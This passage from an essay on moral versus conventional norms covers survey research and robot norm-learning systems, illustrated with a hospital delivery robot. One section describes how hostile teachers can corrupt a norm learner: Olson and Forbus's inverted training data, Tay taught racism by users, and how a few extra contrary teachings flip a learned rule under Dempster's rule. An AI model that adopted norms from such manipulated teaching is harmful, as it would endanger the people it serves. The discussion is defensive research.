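So they put a short survey online, and 1,635 adults completed it, about five in six of them living in the United States. Each person read one story and said whether the act was OK and how bad it was on a scale from 0 to 9. The person then answered the same questions about a second version, in which the time, the place or the authorities' position was different. The researchers varied which version came first. In six of the nine pairs, someone in authority forbade a harmful act in one version and allowed it in the other:

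| Harmful act | OK when forbidden | OK when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse in commando training | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% |
| Abuse of prisoners | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

These results are strong evidence against the claim that people always judge harmful acts independently of authority. Permission changed many people's judgments of commando training, hitting and spanking. It changed far fewer people's judgments in the other cases, and in four of the six cases most people still said the act was wrong when somebody in charge allowed it. Smetana's preschoolers deferred to the teachers in about a third of their answers, so they don't seem very different from these adults.

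Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza criticised the argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. One serious difficulty is that the two versions of each story differ in more than permission. In the version without permission, the teacher who spanks a pupil also disobeys her head teacher and breaks the law. Someone who sees nothing morally wrong with spanking might condemn her for that alone, then drop the objection when the instructions change. That change of mind wouldn't show that authority can cancel a moral wrong.

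The stories may also describe harm without injustice. Turiel's definition covers rights and justice as well as harm, and commandos might reasonably accept bruises as part of their training. Such harm is common in hospitals. A nurse who holds down a confused patient to stop him from pulling out his drip uses force, but a doctor's authorisation may properly affect whether she wrongs him. A robot that had learned that nobody can ever permit force against a patient would misjudge her.

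Kelly and colleagues also varied the period. In one version, an officer on a cargo ship 300 years ago gives a drunken sailor five lashes, and in the other an officer does the same in 2004. Many people thought the whipping was acceptable 300 years ago but not in 2004. But the older story adds that whipping was common, no law forbade it and almost everyone approved of it, so respondents may have been reacting to these facts rather than to the date. They may also have been excusing the officer as a man of his time rather than endorsing what he did.

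Eleven percent of people said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7% said it was OK in the American South. Around nine in ten people condemned it in both places, so it is hard to accept Kelly and colleagues' description of the difference as dramatic. They also found that the order of the two versions affected the answers in most of their stories, and they say it isn't clear how to interpret this.

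### Wrong here, less wrong there

An internet survey made up mostly of Americans can't show how people in general judge harm. Fessler, Barrett and Kanovsky (2015) studied the question in seven societies in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*. They reasoned that if moral judgement evolved to help individuals get on within their own community, people should condemn recent and local wrongs more severely than distant ones, and should pay attention to what authorities say. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) explain in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, a reply to Piazza and Sousa, that under the rival hypothesis moral reasoning is by definition unaffected by time, distance or authority, all else being equal.

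The wrongs in the study included theft, wife-beating and rape, and people judged harmful acts to be less bad when they happened long ago or far away. This extends the finding well beyond American internet users. But a villager who thinks a theft in the next valley matters less than one at home may still think both thieves did wrong. The result shows more clearly that seriousness varies with distance than that moral rules apply only locally.

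Seriousness may also confound the original studies, because their moral wrongs are usually worse than their breaches of convention. Children might be responding partly to how bad an act seems. The philosopher David Shoemaker cites a conference paper by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker, who chose moral and conventional wrongs that children considered equally serious. The children then didn't distinguish the two kinds when judging whether an act's wrongness depended on a rule, or in the reasons they gave. One conference paper can't outweigh decades of published interviews, but it suggests that a robot shouldn't use an act's seriousness to infer the other answers, such as whether its wrongness depends on a rule.

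### How far a convention can change

In *Constraints on Conventions*, Dahl and Waltzer (2019) address the exceptions by focusing on conventions. On their constraint view, people can alter conventions, but only within limits set by other concerns.

A school, for example, may change its uniform from blue to green, since both colours are equally good conventions, but concern for the children rules out a uniform that leaves them freezing or humiliates some of them. The hosts of Bill's dinner can likewise decide whether guests eat with forks or with their hands, but their authority over table manners ends when a practice would make the other guests miserable.

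This explains the dinner-party result better than a choice between "moral" and "conventional" does. People can regard table manners as conventional and still think there are limits to what a host can allow. Those limits don't have to come from harm. Larry Nucci and Turiel found that Orthodox Jewish children in the United States thought no authority could cancel certain religious rules, but didn't think the rules applied to everyone. Here the limit would come from their religion and bind only its members.

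The view doesn't explain as well why poorer children in Recife thought that every school should require a uniform. Saying that they saw tighter limits than children in Philadelphia did only redescribes the difference, unless we can also say which concern set those limits.

### One distinction or several

Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, accept Turiel's findings about children but think it is still unsettled whether people in all cultures give the moral set of answers only for harm, injustice and rights. They note that researchers have hardly ever asked about blasphemy, speaking ill of the dead, marrying a cousin and many other acts that people somewhere regard as grave wrongs. Stich helped design the survey about whipping and spanking, so he is not a neutral judge, but the entry does report the criticisms of that survey.

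The philosopher Victor Kumar argues that moral judgement is a natural kind, as gold is. He says the features of a kind only have to cluster in general, so a few exceptions don't refute his view. Stich thinks the results on adult wrongs pose a major challenge to it. They disagree partly about how many exceptions a kind can have, and more surveys won't settle that by themselves. But there are now more than a few exceptions, including religious rules, disgusting manners, incest, corporal punishment and military training, and they come from several countries.

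The evidence best fits the view that norms have four separate features: how serious a breach is, where the norm applies, who can change it and within what limits, and what it is based on. These features usually go together in simple cases of harm but often vary independently elsewhere. A designer who labels each norm "moral" or "conventional" will get the playground cases right, but the label would lead a robot to expect that a memo can make the bedpan acceptable in the canteen, or that no doctor can authorise the nurse to hold her patient down. It would be safer to record the four features separately and ask people about each instead of inferring three from one.

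It also matters whom the designer asks. The records that Malle and colleagues propose include the community that holds a norm, but an entry such as "this hospital" may cover several communities that disagree about whether a rule is moral or conventional. Researchers often recruit students because they are easy to find. In Haidt's study, the Philadelphia students were the group least likely to say that harmless acts that offended them were universally wrong. A robot that learned only from people like them would treat many rules as local customs, including some that the hospital's patients, porters and cleaners consider binding everywhere.

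## Are queueing, greeting and ownership only conventions?

Robots that work among people often have to learn to wait their turn, greet people and leave other people's belongings alone. Each of these norms, like hospital confidentiality, is partly conventional and partly moral. One hospital may have people line up for the lift while another hands out numbered tickets, and either system works. But someone who ignores the local system usually takes someone else's turn.

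### Queueing

Where a line forms is arbitrary, and the order of service is partly arbitrary too. White, Bhui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles* that serving people in order of arrival is inefficient when waiting is worse for some of them than for others.

When a porter jumps the queue for the lift, everyone he passes waits longer. They object because, under the local rule, their turn came before his. The delay alone doesn't wrong them, because the people who arrived before them delay them too.

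People don't object to every queue-jumper, though. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, and about people who wanted to skip it. The study used 25 reasons for skipping, such as needing a new soup spoon after dropping one, being diabetic and urgently needing sugar, or simply wanting a sandwich. Participants said whether each person could go to the front. They also estimated how this would affect that person and the people in line, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation did it.

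The share of people who approved of cutting in line varied by degrees from case to case. A flat rule against cutting doesn't explain this, and neither does a rule that allows it only for people who don't want the main service, such as the man who needs a spoon. People's verdicts correlated more strongly with their estimates of what would happen if everyone did it than with any other estimate, while the estimated benefit to the cutter had no detectable influence. But because the same people gave both the estimates and the verdicts, some may have predicted bad consequences because they already disapproved.

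*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a further study with 403 participants. It added a classroom setting and varied the length of the delay, the cutter's need, and whether the cutter had already waited. In one scenario, for example, the cutter had already queued for an apple that turned out to be rotten.

White and colleagues examined this last factor by showing cartoons of schoolchildren queueing for a snack to two groups of American adults, 48 in the first study and 200 in the second. The adults were much less willing to let a child go to the front for a snack than for something minor like a napkin. In the second study, the adults also considered whether the child had already waited and what the child had received. For example, one boy had waited his full turn and received a bag of cookies, half of them crushed. The researchers suggest that people judge such cases by the purpose of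 the line, which is to give the reward to those who wait. If so, the boy who goes back to the front for better cookies breaks the rule against cutting but respects its purpose.

They also tested whether people think of queueing as a bargain. I let you in when you are desperate, and somebody does the same for me another day. Gad Allon and Eran Hanany had worked out when self-interested people would keep such a bargain:

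δ / (1 − δ) ≥ [c_L / (c_H − c_L)] × [1 / (α(1 − α))]

Here c_H is how bad waiting is for a person in a hurry, c_L is how bad it is for everyone else, α is the share of people in a hurry, and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much people value future turns. If waiting is five times as bad for people in a hurry and half of people are in a hurry, the bargain holds as long as δ is at least 0.5. If nine in ten are in a hurry, δ must be at least about 0.74, because the few who can wait have to give way constantly. Porters would soon become unwilling to give way to a delivery robot that called every delivery urgent.

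A model that combined the bargain with the line's purpose predicted people's average answers best, but a model using only the purpose did considerably better than one using only the bargain. The researchers tested their models on the same few stories they had fitted them to, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What if everyone did it?

People who object to a queue-jumper often ask what would happen if everyone did that. Using this question to decide whether an act is permissible is called universalisation, and it has a long history in moral philosophy, most famously in Kant. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) put the question more carefully, asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but it doesn't collapse when everyone is free to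 become one, because few people want to.

The main experiment concerned a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish. A new hook catches far more fish, but if more than seven people use it, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version the others don't want more fish, and in another they would like to use the hook but hold back to protect the lake. John's hook does no damage in either version, yet 76% of participants accepted his using it in the first and only 44% in the second.

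Participants may have assumed that neighbours who hold back must have a rule against the hook, so the researchers wrote another pair of stories in which all the neighbours were interested but had committed themselves to traditional fishing. In these stories, 51% of participants accepted John's plan when too many hooks would destroy the fish, compared with 93% when no number of hooks could. The neighbours behaved the same way in both stories, so their behaviour can't explain the difference.

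Levine and colleagues express the idea as a formula for the probability that someone finds an act acceptable:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(0) is everyone's total welfare if nobody acts, and U(n) is their total welfare if all n people who want to act do so. The number τ measures how much the difference between U(0) and U(n) matters to the person judging, and β measures any general leaning towards yes or no. If n hooks would destroy the fish, U(n) falls far below U(0) and P drops.

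Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, applied the idea to queues. They made short videos of a game in which eight characters line up to fetch water and one leaves the line and heads straight for the water. The videos used 39 maps that varied in the number of wells and the shape of the paths. One group of 49 people rated how morally acceptable it was for the character to leave the line. Another group of 50 estimated how much better or worse off everyone would be if they all felt free to do so.

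The researchers also simulated this on a computer, by letting all eight characters take the shortest way to the water and get in each other's way. They measured the result as

ΔW = (total time if all stay in line − total time if all may leave) / (time the last character takes if all stay in line)

and averaged it over five simulations of each map. A positive number means that abandoning the line saves time. They used the same measure for the actual case, in which only one character leaves, and added measures of harm and inequality.

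In one map, two characters at a time can enter a narrow path to a well. A third character cuts the line, which slightly reduces the total time and barely delays the others. Participants still judged this wrong. In the simulation, the path would jam if everyone tried it, which may explain why.

Across all the maps, the measures together correlated with people's average verdicts at 0.89, compared with 0.84 without universalisation. So universalisation improves the predictions, but the actual effects of leaving the line predict most of the verdicts without it. No participant condemned the character every time.

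People also differ in how they judge. Universalisation helped predict the verdicts of 64% of participants in the water game. In one of the fishing studies, by contrast, 55% of people approved of John's hook no matter how many others wanted one, and 18% always disapproved. Only 27% changed their answers in roughly the way universalisation predicts. A robot that judged actions by what would happen if everyone did them would therefore reason like many people, but far from all.

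The question "What if everyone did that?" also suits robots because they can share software. When a porter skips the queue, the other porters may or may not copy him. But if a hospital runs ten delivery robots on the same software, a rule that lets one skip the queue will let them all do it, so universalisation is close to ordinary prediction.

Working out the answer can take a lot of computation, because each person's best move depends on everyone else's. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems use quicker rules of thumb to approximate the agreements rational people would reach.

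### Greeting

People greet each other with handshakes, bows, nods and kisses, and no gesture is naturally better than the others. But a surgeon who shakes hands with every doctor in the room and ignores the nurse insults her, even if she doesn't like handshakes.

Sarah Buss explains this in *Appearing Respectful* (1999) by arguing that the essential point of manners is to acknowledge openly that other people deserve respect. On her view, being rude to someone is itself a way of treating them badly, even if it causes no further harm. Cheshire Calhoun argues in *The Virtue of Civility* (2000) that civility consists in displaying respect, tolerance or consideration, and that a display works only if other people can read it. Civil people therefore have to use the signs that their society recognises, much as a speaker has to use words that listeners know. So the surgeon can't excuse his failure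 to greet nurses by saying that he respects them privately.

Philippa Foot had used etiquette for a more sceptical purpose in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Many philosophers, following Kant, thought that moral demands differ from other demands in applying to people regardless of what they want. Foot replied that the rules of etiquette also apply in this way. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation, even from someone who thinks the rule is nonsense. Yet hardly anyone believes that he therefore has a reason to comply. She concluded that even if moral demands apply to people regardless of what they want, it doesn't follow that everyone has a reason to obey them, though she later abandoned this view of moral reasons.

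Her comparison is a useful warning for anyone who teaches a robot by instruction. "You must knock before entering" and "you must not push patients" have the same unconditional form, so the robot can't tell from the wording which is etiquette. But Foot's example, writing in the third person, is among the most trivial rules of etiquette. Someone may have no reason to follow it and still have a good reason not to snub his host. Buss and Calhoun can explain that reason, because the host will take a snub as contempt.

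Confucian ethics treats the form of a greeting and the respect it expresses together. *Li*, usually translated as ritual propriety, covers both ceremonies and everyday manners, and through it people express and cultivate proper regard for one another. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that ritual calls for a linen cap but people now wear silk, which is more frugal, and he follows them. Ritual also calls for bowing before going up into the hall. People now bow after going up, which he finds arrogant, so he continues to bow below even though the majority don't. He accepts the first change but not the second because, in his view, only the second alters what the practice expresses.

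Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and colleagues applied this tradition to robot ethics in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (2020). They argue that a robot should sometimes rebuke a person who asks it to do something wrong, even though this may be impolite, because a robot's replies can influence people's moral development. On this view, a robot that always put politeness first would have learned the outward forms of *li* but not their purpose.

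A delivery robot probably doesn't feel respect for the people it greets, so its "good morning" may not express any. But it can still insult people. If it greets the doctors and says nothing to the cleaners, the cleaners may reasonably conclude that whoever programmed it thinks less of them.

### Ownership

Law and custom largely decide who owns what. In one staff kitchen, unlabelled milk is for everybody, while in another it belongs to whoever bought it. But if the milk belongs to a nurse, a robot that pours it away leaves her without milk and also overrides her right to decide what happens to it. Her right can be overridden even when she loses nothing, as when a colleague takes her diary without asking, reads it and puts it back.

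Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns who owns which objects and what it may do with them, and ran it on Baxter, a two-armed robot. Their opening example is a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and is told "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn from this that the mug belongs to Casey and that this is why it must not pick it up.

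The system separately stores the probability that each person owns each object, what people have allowed or forbidden it to do with particular objects, and general rules such as "forbid throwing away if owned by anyone". When a person forbids an action on an object, the system looks for a general rule that covers this case without covering many cases that people have allowed. When a person allows something that a rule forbids, the system narrows the rule. People can also state a rule outright.

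To guess who owns an unclaimed object, the system uses the object's position and colour and the time when each person last handled it. Prohibitions provide further evidence, through Bayes' rule:

P(owned by A | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned by A) × P(owned by A) / P(forbidden)

In an invented example, Alexis and Blake each have an independent 30% chance of owning a cup, and the only known rule against throwing things away applies to owned objects. Throwing the cup away is therefore forbidden if either of them owns it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If a person then stops the robot from throwing the cup away, the chance that Alexis owns it rises to 0.3 / 0.51, or about 59%, and so does the chance that Blake owns it.

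Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three simulated people owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the other five. The system had to discover that it must not throw away anybody's blocks, pick up the second person's blocks, or collect red ones. The table shows how often the rules it learned gave the right answer about what was allowed:

| Permissions supplied | Owners known for certain | Owners known with 40–80% certainty |
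|---|---|---|
| For all the blocks | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| For half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| For a quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A system that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time. With few permissions or uncertain owners, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones, even when they led to the right answers. In another test, the system had to throw away every block it was allowed to and was corrected after each mistake. It made about 6 mistakes over 20 blocks, compared with 15 for a system that assumed everything was allowed.

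These are good results for so few examples. But the system learned the ban on collecting red blocks, which protects nobody, in the same way as the ban on throwing away people's belongings, and stored both in the same form.

In a video demonstration, Jake asks the robot to throw away an object that it has recorded as Xuan's, and it refuses and apologises. Jake then claims that the object is his alone, and the robot throws it away. This is a sensible correction if Jake is telling the truth, but if he is lying, the robot has thrown away Xuan's property. In some communities, saying "that's mine" may be the accepted way to claim an unowned block, but it doesn't cancel another person's ownership in any community. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't yet represent borrowing, or the rights and duties that come with ownership.

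### How breaking a convention does harm

In *Moraliser les conventions*, Dubreuil (2011) questions whether moral norms and conventions are different kinds of rule. In his account, conventions depend on their social context because that context shapes what people expect, sets the reference points from which they count gains and losses, and helps onlookers judge whether anyone has been harmed and how seriously.

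All three apply in the hospital. A porter who is next in line for the lift expects to catch it and plans his round accordingly. If the robot goes first, he sees this as losing his place, though he wouldn't if medication always had priority. Silence seems hostile where everybody says good morning, but not where people rarely speak in corridors.

Driving on the right is a harder test because it seems to be purely a convention. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right on 3 September 1967. Anyone who drove on the right the day before, or on the left the day after, would have endangered oncoming traffic. As in the hospital corridor, the convention determined which side was dangerous by changing where other drivers expected to meet traffic, just as Dubreuil's account predicts.

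Universalisation, which asks what would happen if everyone did the same thing, gives the wrong answer about which side of the road to drive on. If everyone drove on the left, there would be no problem, yet it would be badly wrong for one person to do so where everyone else drives on the right. Levine and colleagues accept this and say that the question makes little sense for coordination problems. A robot car therefore needs to know what other drivers will actually do, which it can't learn from a thought experiment.

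Even so, Dubreuil's mechanism doesn't remove the difference between moral norms and conventions. A child pushed off a swing gets hurt whatever anyone expected, whereas breaking a convention doesn't always do harm. Driving on the wrong side of an empty road with a clear view endangers nobody, and a pupil who comes to school in pyjamas may surprise the class without harming anyone. The mechanism explains when a breach of convention is also a moral wrong, which is a more modest result but probably more useful for a robot.

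Expectations can also be unjust. If the doctors in a hospital expect cleaners to give up their places in the queue, a cleaner who refuses disappoints them but doesn't wrong them. Valentini's *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms* allows for this. She argues that we owe respect to people's commitments, and that this respect requires us to follow norms that rest on such commitments, as long as the norms don't conflict with morality.

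Lovett, in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, rejects Valentini's explanation. He thinks people have joint obligations, such as allocating goods fairly, and that shared norms are the most reliable way to meet them. On his account, the queue-jumper fails to do his share of a common task, whereas Valentini thinks he slights the people committed to the queue. Both accounts imply that the duty to queue depends on local practice.

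### Working in another country

In *When in Rome*, Valentini (2016) says she dutifully queues for the bus in England, but in Italy the idea doesn't even occur to her. A Canadian writing for CAS LMU's *the rules we live by* describes gasping on a German railway platform when passengers all rushed for the doors at once instead of boarding in order of arrival.

If the hospital's robot moved to a place like that and kept queueing, it might never get into the lift, because there would be no line to join. It might do worse if it concluded that turns no longer mattered. In Spain, people arriving in a waiting room often ask who is last and then sit wherever they like. A robot would see no line, but everybody there knows whose turn is next. The robot needs to find out whether people keep track of turns and, if so, how. Even where they don't, it mustn't push past a patient on crutches.

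The robot has to learn which greetings people read as respectful and which as contemptuous, and then use the respectful ones with cleaners as well as surgeons. It also needs to learn how the people around it mark, lend, share and abandon belongings. Until it has, it should ask before throwing anything away, because an apology usually makes up for a mistaken greeting but can't bring back a photograph that the robot has put in the incinerator.

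## What is lost when a robot learns all norms in the same way?

The robot that Tan and colleagues taught about ownership learned a pointless ban on collecting red blocks in the same way as a ban on throwing away people's belongings. Many norm-learning systems likewise use one procedure and one kind of evidence for every norm, and don't record whether a norm is based on harm or custom. This has advantages, since designers don't have to settle what morality is and the robot can learn from anybody who works in the hospital. The drawbacks are clearest in systems simple enough to check with a calculator.

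### From people's answers to norms

Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, showed 360 people photographs of everyday scenes, such as a library and a jogging path, and asked about 14 actions in each. Some people judged whether each action was permitted there, others whether it was forbidden, and others whether one was supposed to do it. Earlier participants had listed half of the actions for that scene and the other half for different scenes. People accepted 97% of the actions listed for the scene as permitted, but only 66% of those listed for other scenes.

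The researchers then gave an algorithm 30 people's answers about each of two scenes, the library and the jogging path, one person at a time. For every action, the algorithm keeps an interval between 0 and 1. The interval starts wide and narrows as answers come in, while its centre moves towards the share of people who said yes. Running was on the list of actions for both scenes, and the algorithm correctly learned that people permit it on the path but not in the library.

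The intervals come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence that the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in 1976. The lower end is the belief in a claim, which is the total weight of the evidence that supports it. The upper end is its plausibility, which is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it. A robot with no evidence about an act has the interval [0, 1]. A robot with a lot of evidence from people who disagree with each other might have [0.48, 0.52]. An ordinary probability of 0.5 could describe either robot, but the intervals distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

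Evidence can also support a set of answers without favouring one of them. Olson and Forbus imagine a child on a first visit to a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. Nobody objects, so throwing shells there is probably either obligatory or optional, but the visitor can't tell which. The theory can give weight to "obligatory or optional" without dividing that weight between the two.

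In Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm, each new answer d changes the belief in a norm N by a weighted average:

Bel_new(N) = p₁ × Bel_old(N) + p₂ × Bel(N | d)

The designer chooses p₁ and p₂, which add up to 1. The algorithm updates plausibility in the same way. The researchers gave all participants equal weight, though the format lets a designer give an expert more weight.

The algorithm is meant only to estimate what share of a community permits an act, and it does that well. If 95% of a hospital's staff said the robot may enter the lift first, the interval would settle near 0.95. It would settle there too if 95% said the robot may push past a patient on crutches.

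### Three teachers against six

The program that Olson and Forbus taught with sentences from etiquette books combines evidence differently, using Dempster's rule. Each sentence, such as "You should not eat in the bathroom", gives some weight to one deontic status and leaves the rest uncommitted. To combine two bodies of evidence, the program multiplies each weight in one by each weight in the other. When two pieces of evidence are compatible, their product supports whatever they have in common. When they contradict each other, the program discards the product, then scales up what remains so that it adds up to 1. In symbols,

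m(C) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all A and B whose overlap is C] / (1 − K)

where K is the total of the discarded products.

Suppose three nurses each tell the robot that some act is impermissible, and each teaching supports that claim with 0.6 and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Multiplying the uncommitted shares gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 for the combined evidence. Belief that the act is impermissible is therefore 0.936, and its plausibility is 1 because nobody has said otherwise. The program accepts a norm when the midpoint of belief and plausibility reaches 0.9. Here the midpoint is 0.968, so the robot accepts the prohibition.

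Then other people start telling the robot that the same act is obligatory, also with a support of 0.6 each. Six such teachings together give 1 − 0.4⁶ = 0.9959 to "obligatory" and leave 0.0041 uncommitted. Combining them with the nurses' teachings gives these products:

- obligatory: 0.9959 × 0.064 = 0.0637
- impermissible: 0.0041 × 0.936 = 0.0038
- uncommitted: 0.0041 × 0.064 = 0.0003
- contradictory, and so discarded: 0.9959 × 0.936 = 0.9322

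What remains adds up to 0.0678, and 0.0637 / 0.0678 is about 0.94. The robot now believes that the act is obligatory. Five contrary teachings would not have been enough:

| Contrary teachings | Belief: impermissible | Belief: obligatory | Midpoint for "obligatory" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.936 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 0.709 | 0.718 |
| 5 | 0.130 | 0.861 | 0.865 |
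| 6 | 0.057 | 0.940 | 0.942 |

The confidence in the last row is odd because the rule discards 93% of the weight as contradiction and calculates belief from the other 7%. The result depends almost entirely on the difference in numbers between the two sides. If 100 people called the act impermissible and 103 called it obligatory, belief in "obligatory" would again be 0.94, although a person would conclude that the hospital was about evenly split. Olson and Forbus actually give each teaching a support of 0.9, which makes the program even more changeable, since four teachings are then enough to outweigh three.

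The rule counts each teaching as if it came from a different person, so a visitor who says the same thing six times counts as six people unless the designer prevents this. The order of the teachings doesn't matter either, so what the three nurses taught gets no extra weight for coming first.

These calculations are the same whether the act is hitting somebody or queueing on the left. It is sensible for the robot to revise its queueing rule when six people tell it to, because the hospital may have moved the line to the other side of the lift, and their agreement is good evidence that it has. But if six people tell the robot that it must hit patients, it should start to doubt that they are reliable.

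### Bad teachers

Olson and Forbus (2023) later tested something close to this in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*. They collected 133 descriptions of transgressions from psychologists' studies of the moral/conventional distinction and reversed every evaluation. In this "Inverted World", people must hit each other, talk back to their teachers and eat with their fingers. Without duplicates, the list contained 34 moral and 75 conventional cases.

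The plain learner got all 34 moral cases wrong and adopted all 75 inverted conventions. It had followed its training in both cases, and adopting the conventions was the right result, since a visitor to a country where everyone eats with their fingers should probably do the same. When trained on the original evaluations, the same learner correctly answered every question about what was permissible. A perfect score on ordinary data therefore does not show how a learner will respond to bad teachers. Olson and Forbus's remedy is to build in a few moral axioms that no amount of evidence can overturn.

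A complete reversal is an extreme test. No hospital has a staff who unanimously recommend hitting, and a few pranksters would struggle to corrupt a robot that learned its norms by averaging thousands of answers. How much they would struggle depends on how heavily the robot weights new answers. If each new answer had a weight of 0.1 in Sarathy and colleagues' weighted average, the latest seven answers would make up about half of the estimate.

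A more realistic danger for robots that learn from the public is that some people will deliberately teach them badly. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to chat like a young American and learn from the people it talked to on Twitter. Users set out to teach it racism and abuse, and within a day it was posting plenty of both. Microsoft took it offline and apologised. Tay is limited evidence about norm learning, because it had no explicit norms and some of its worst posts came from users who told it to repeat what they said. But it does show that people may try to corrupt a machine that anyone can teach.

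A designer can guard against bad teaching by making the robot trust some teachers less than others. Dempster–Shafer theory makes this easy because the designer can lower the support that each teaching receives, but it is hard to know whom to distrust. For the queue, a reliable teacher is someone who knows how this hospital does things, so the robot can check what one porter says against what other porters do. If the porters have all agreed to mislead the robot about hitting, that check will only confirm what they told it. The robot could notice the deception only if it had some view of its own about hurting people.

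### Places without data

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, simulated two agents walking from a library into a boardroom and learning what people permit in each. The agents had data on drinking in the boardroom but not in the library. The first agent always knew which room it was in, and its final interval for drinking was [0.44, 0.81] in the boardroom and [0, 1] in the library.

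Complete ignorance is appropriate for drinks, since a library may well have different rules. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) describes a humanoid robot, Pepper, that uses the same kind of intervals. Pepper starts a new norm whenever it meets a new context and updates the interval from a human partner's answers. If the delivery robot worked like this and the hospital opened a new wing, it would start there with [0, 1] for greeting visitors, and asking would be sensible. But it would also start with [0, 1] for pushing past a patient on crutches. The four-year-olds in Smetana and colleagues' study mostly judged that hurting someone would still be wrong at another school, without any evidence from that school.

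The second simulated agent wasn't sure where it was as it approached the boardroom door, so it counted some of what it saw in the boardroom as evidence about the library. Only 42% of people thought talking was permitted in the library, but this agent's interval was [0.57, 0.78]. A robot that confuses a ward with a corridor could learn the wrong norms about noise in the same way. The confusion wouldn't affect its norm against knocking people over if it treated that norm as holding everywhere.

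Olson and Forbus's program can learn a norm that isn't tied to a particular place. It files "You should not steal" under location in general, because the sentence doesn't mention a place. That helps, but it makes a norm's scope depend on the teacher's choice of words. A nurse who says "don't push people in the corridor" has probably mentioned the corridor only because she is standing in it. In their 2023 paper, Olson and Forbus still leave to future work the problem of generalising from one context to another, such as from smoking in homes to smoking in coffee shops.

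### A manager's permission

A robot that learns all norms in the same way can give a superior's permission too little weight or too much. As an example of too little, suppose ten people have taught the robot, with a support of 0.6 each, that it must not enter the lift ahead of those waiting. The hospital's manager then announces that medication now has priority, so the robot may go first. Even if her announcement has a support of 0.9, the robot's belief that going first is optional stays below 0.001, so it keeps waiting and the medication keeps arriving late.

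The designer could give the manager's word more weight. It would need a support of about 0.99999 to overcome the ten earlier teachings. But with that much weight, the manager could also persuade the robot that it may shove patients aside, even if ten people had taught it not to, so no single setting is right for both norms.

The robot's mistake is to treat the manager's announcement as a report of the existing rule. A porter who says that medication doesn't have priority is describing the hospital's rule, and he may be misinformed. When the manager says that medication now has priority, she changes the rule, and the ten earlier teachings are out of date, but her announcement can't change whether shoving patients hurts them.

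Olson and Forbus mention a possible improvement. Their program records the source of each piece of evidence, so a designer could let one instruction settle a question regardless of what the robot has observed. The designer would still have to decide whose instructions settle which questions. They couldn't simply give managers power over conventions and nobody power over moral norms, because a doctor's authority can bear on a moral question, as it does when the nurse restrains a confused patient.

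### Rare and grave harms

Suppose a porter once told the robot never to stop in front of the resuscitation room, because a team may have to rush somebody in. The robot seldom goes there, and nobody has mentioned the rule since. One teaching with a support of 0.6 gives the interval [0.6, 1], whose midpoint of 0.8 is too low for the robot to accept the norm. Two people have told it to say good morning, which gives [0.84, 1] and a midpoint of 0.92, high enough for the robot to accept that norm. The robot therefore greets people reliably but might still stop in front of the resuscitation room.

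The same problem affects prohibitions in general. Sarathy and colleagues report that people agree less about what is forbidden in a scene than about what is permitted or prescribed. Many moral norms are prohibitions, so a robot that requires strong agreement before accepting a norm may have the least confidence in the norms that are most important for it to learn.

A sensible robot would act on a weak suspicion when a mistake could kill someone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, provide a way to do this. Their simulated agents collect apples in a landscape divided into territories, beside a river that gradually gets polluted. One possible norm forbids taking apples from someone else's territory. Another requires agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than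 30% polluted. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of norms, and it infers a norm when they seem to act against their own interests, for example by walking past a neighbour's apples. It then subtracts an expected cost from the reward of any act that might break a norm:

expected cost = probability that the norm holds × cost of breaking it

Suppose the designer sets the penalty for omitting a greeting at 1 and the penalty for blocking the resuscitation room at 1,000. Even if the robot thinks there is only a 5% chance that the norm against blocking the room holds, the expected penalty for breaking it is 50, far more than the maximum of 1 for omitting a greeting.

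But the designer sets these costs, and the agents learn only the probability by watching one another. If everyone in the hospital says good morning and everyone keeps clear of the resuscitation room, the robot has much the same evidence for both norms and no hint that one matters a thousand times as much as the other.

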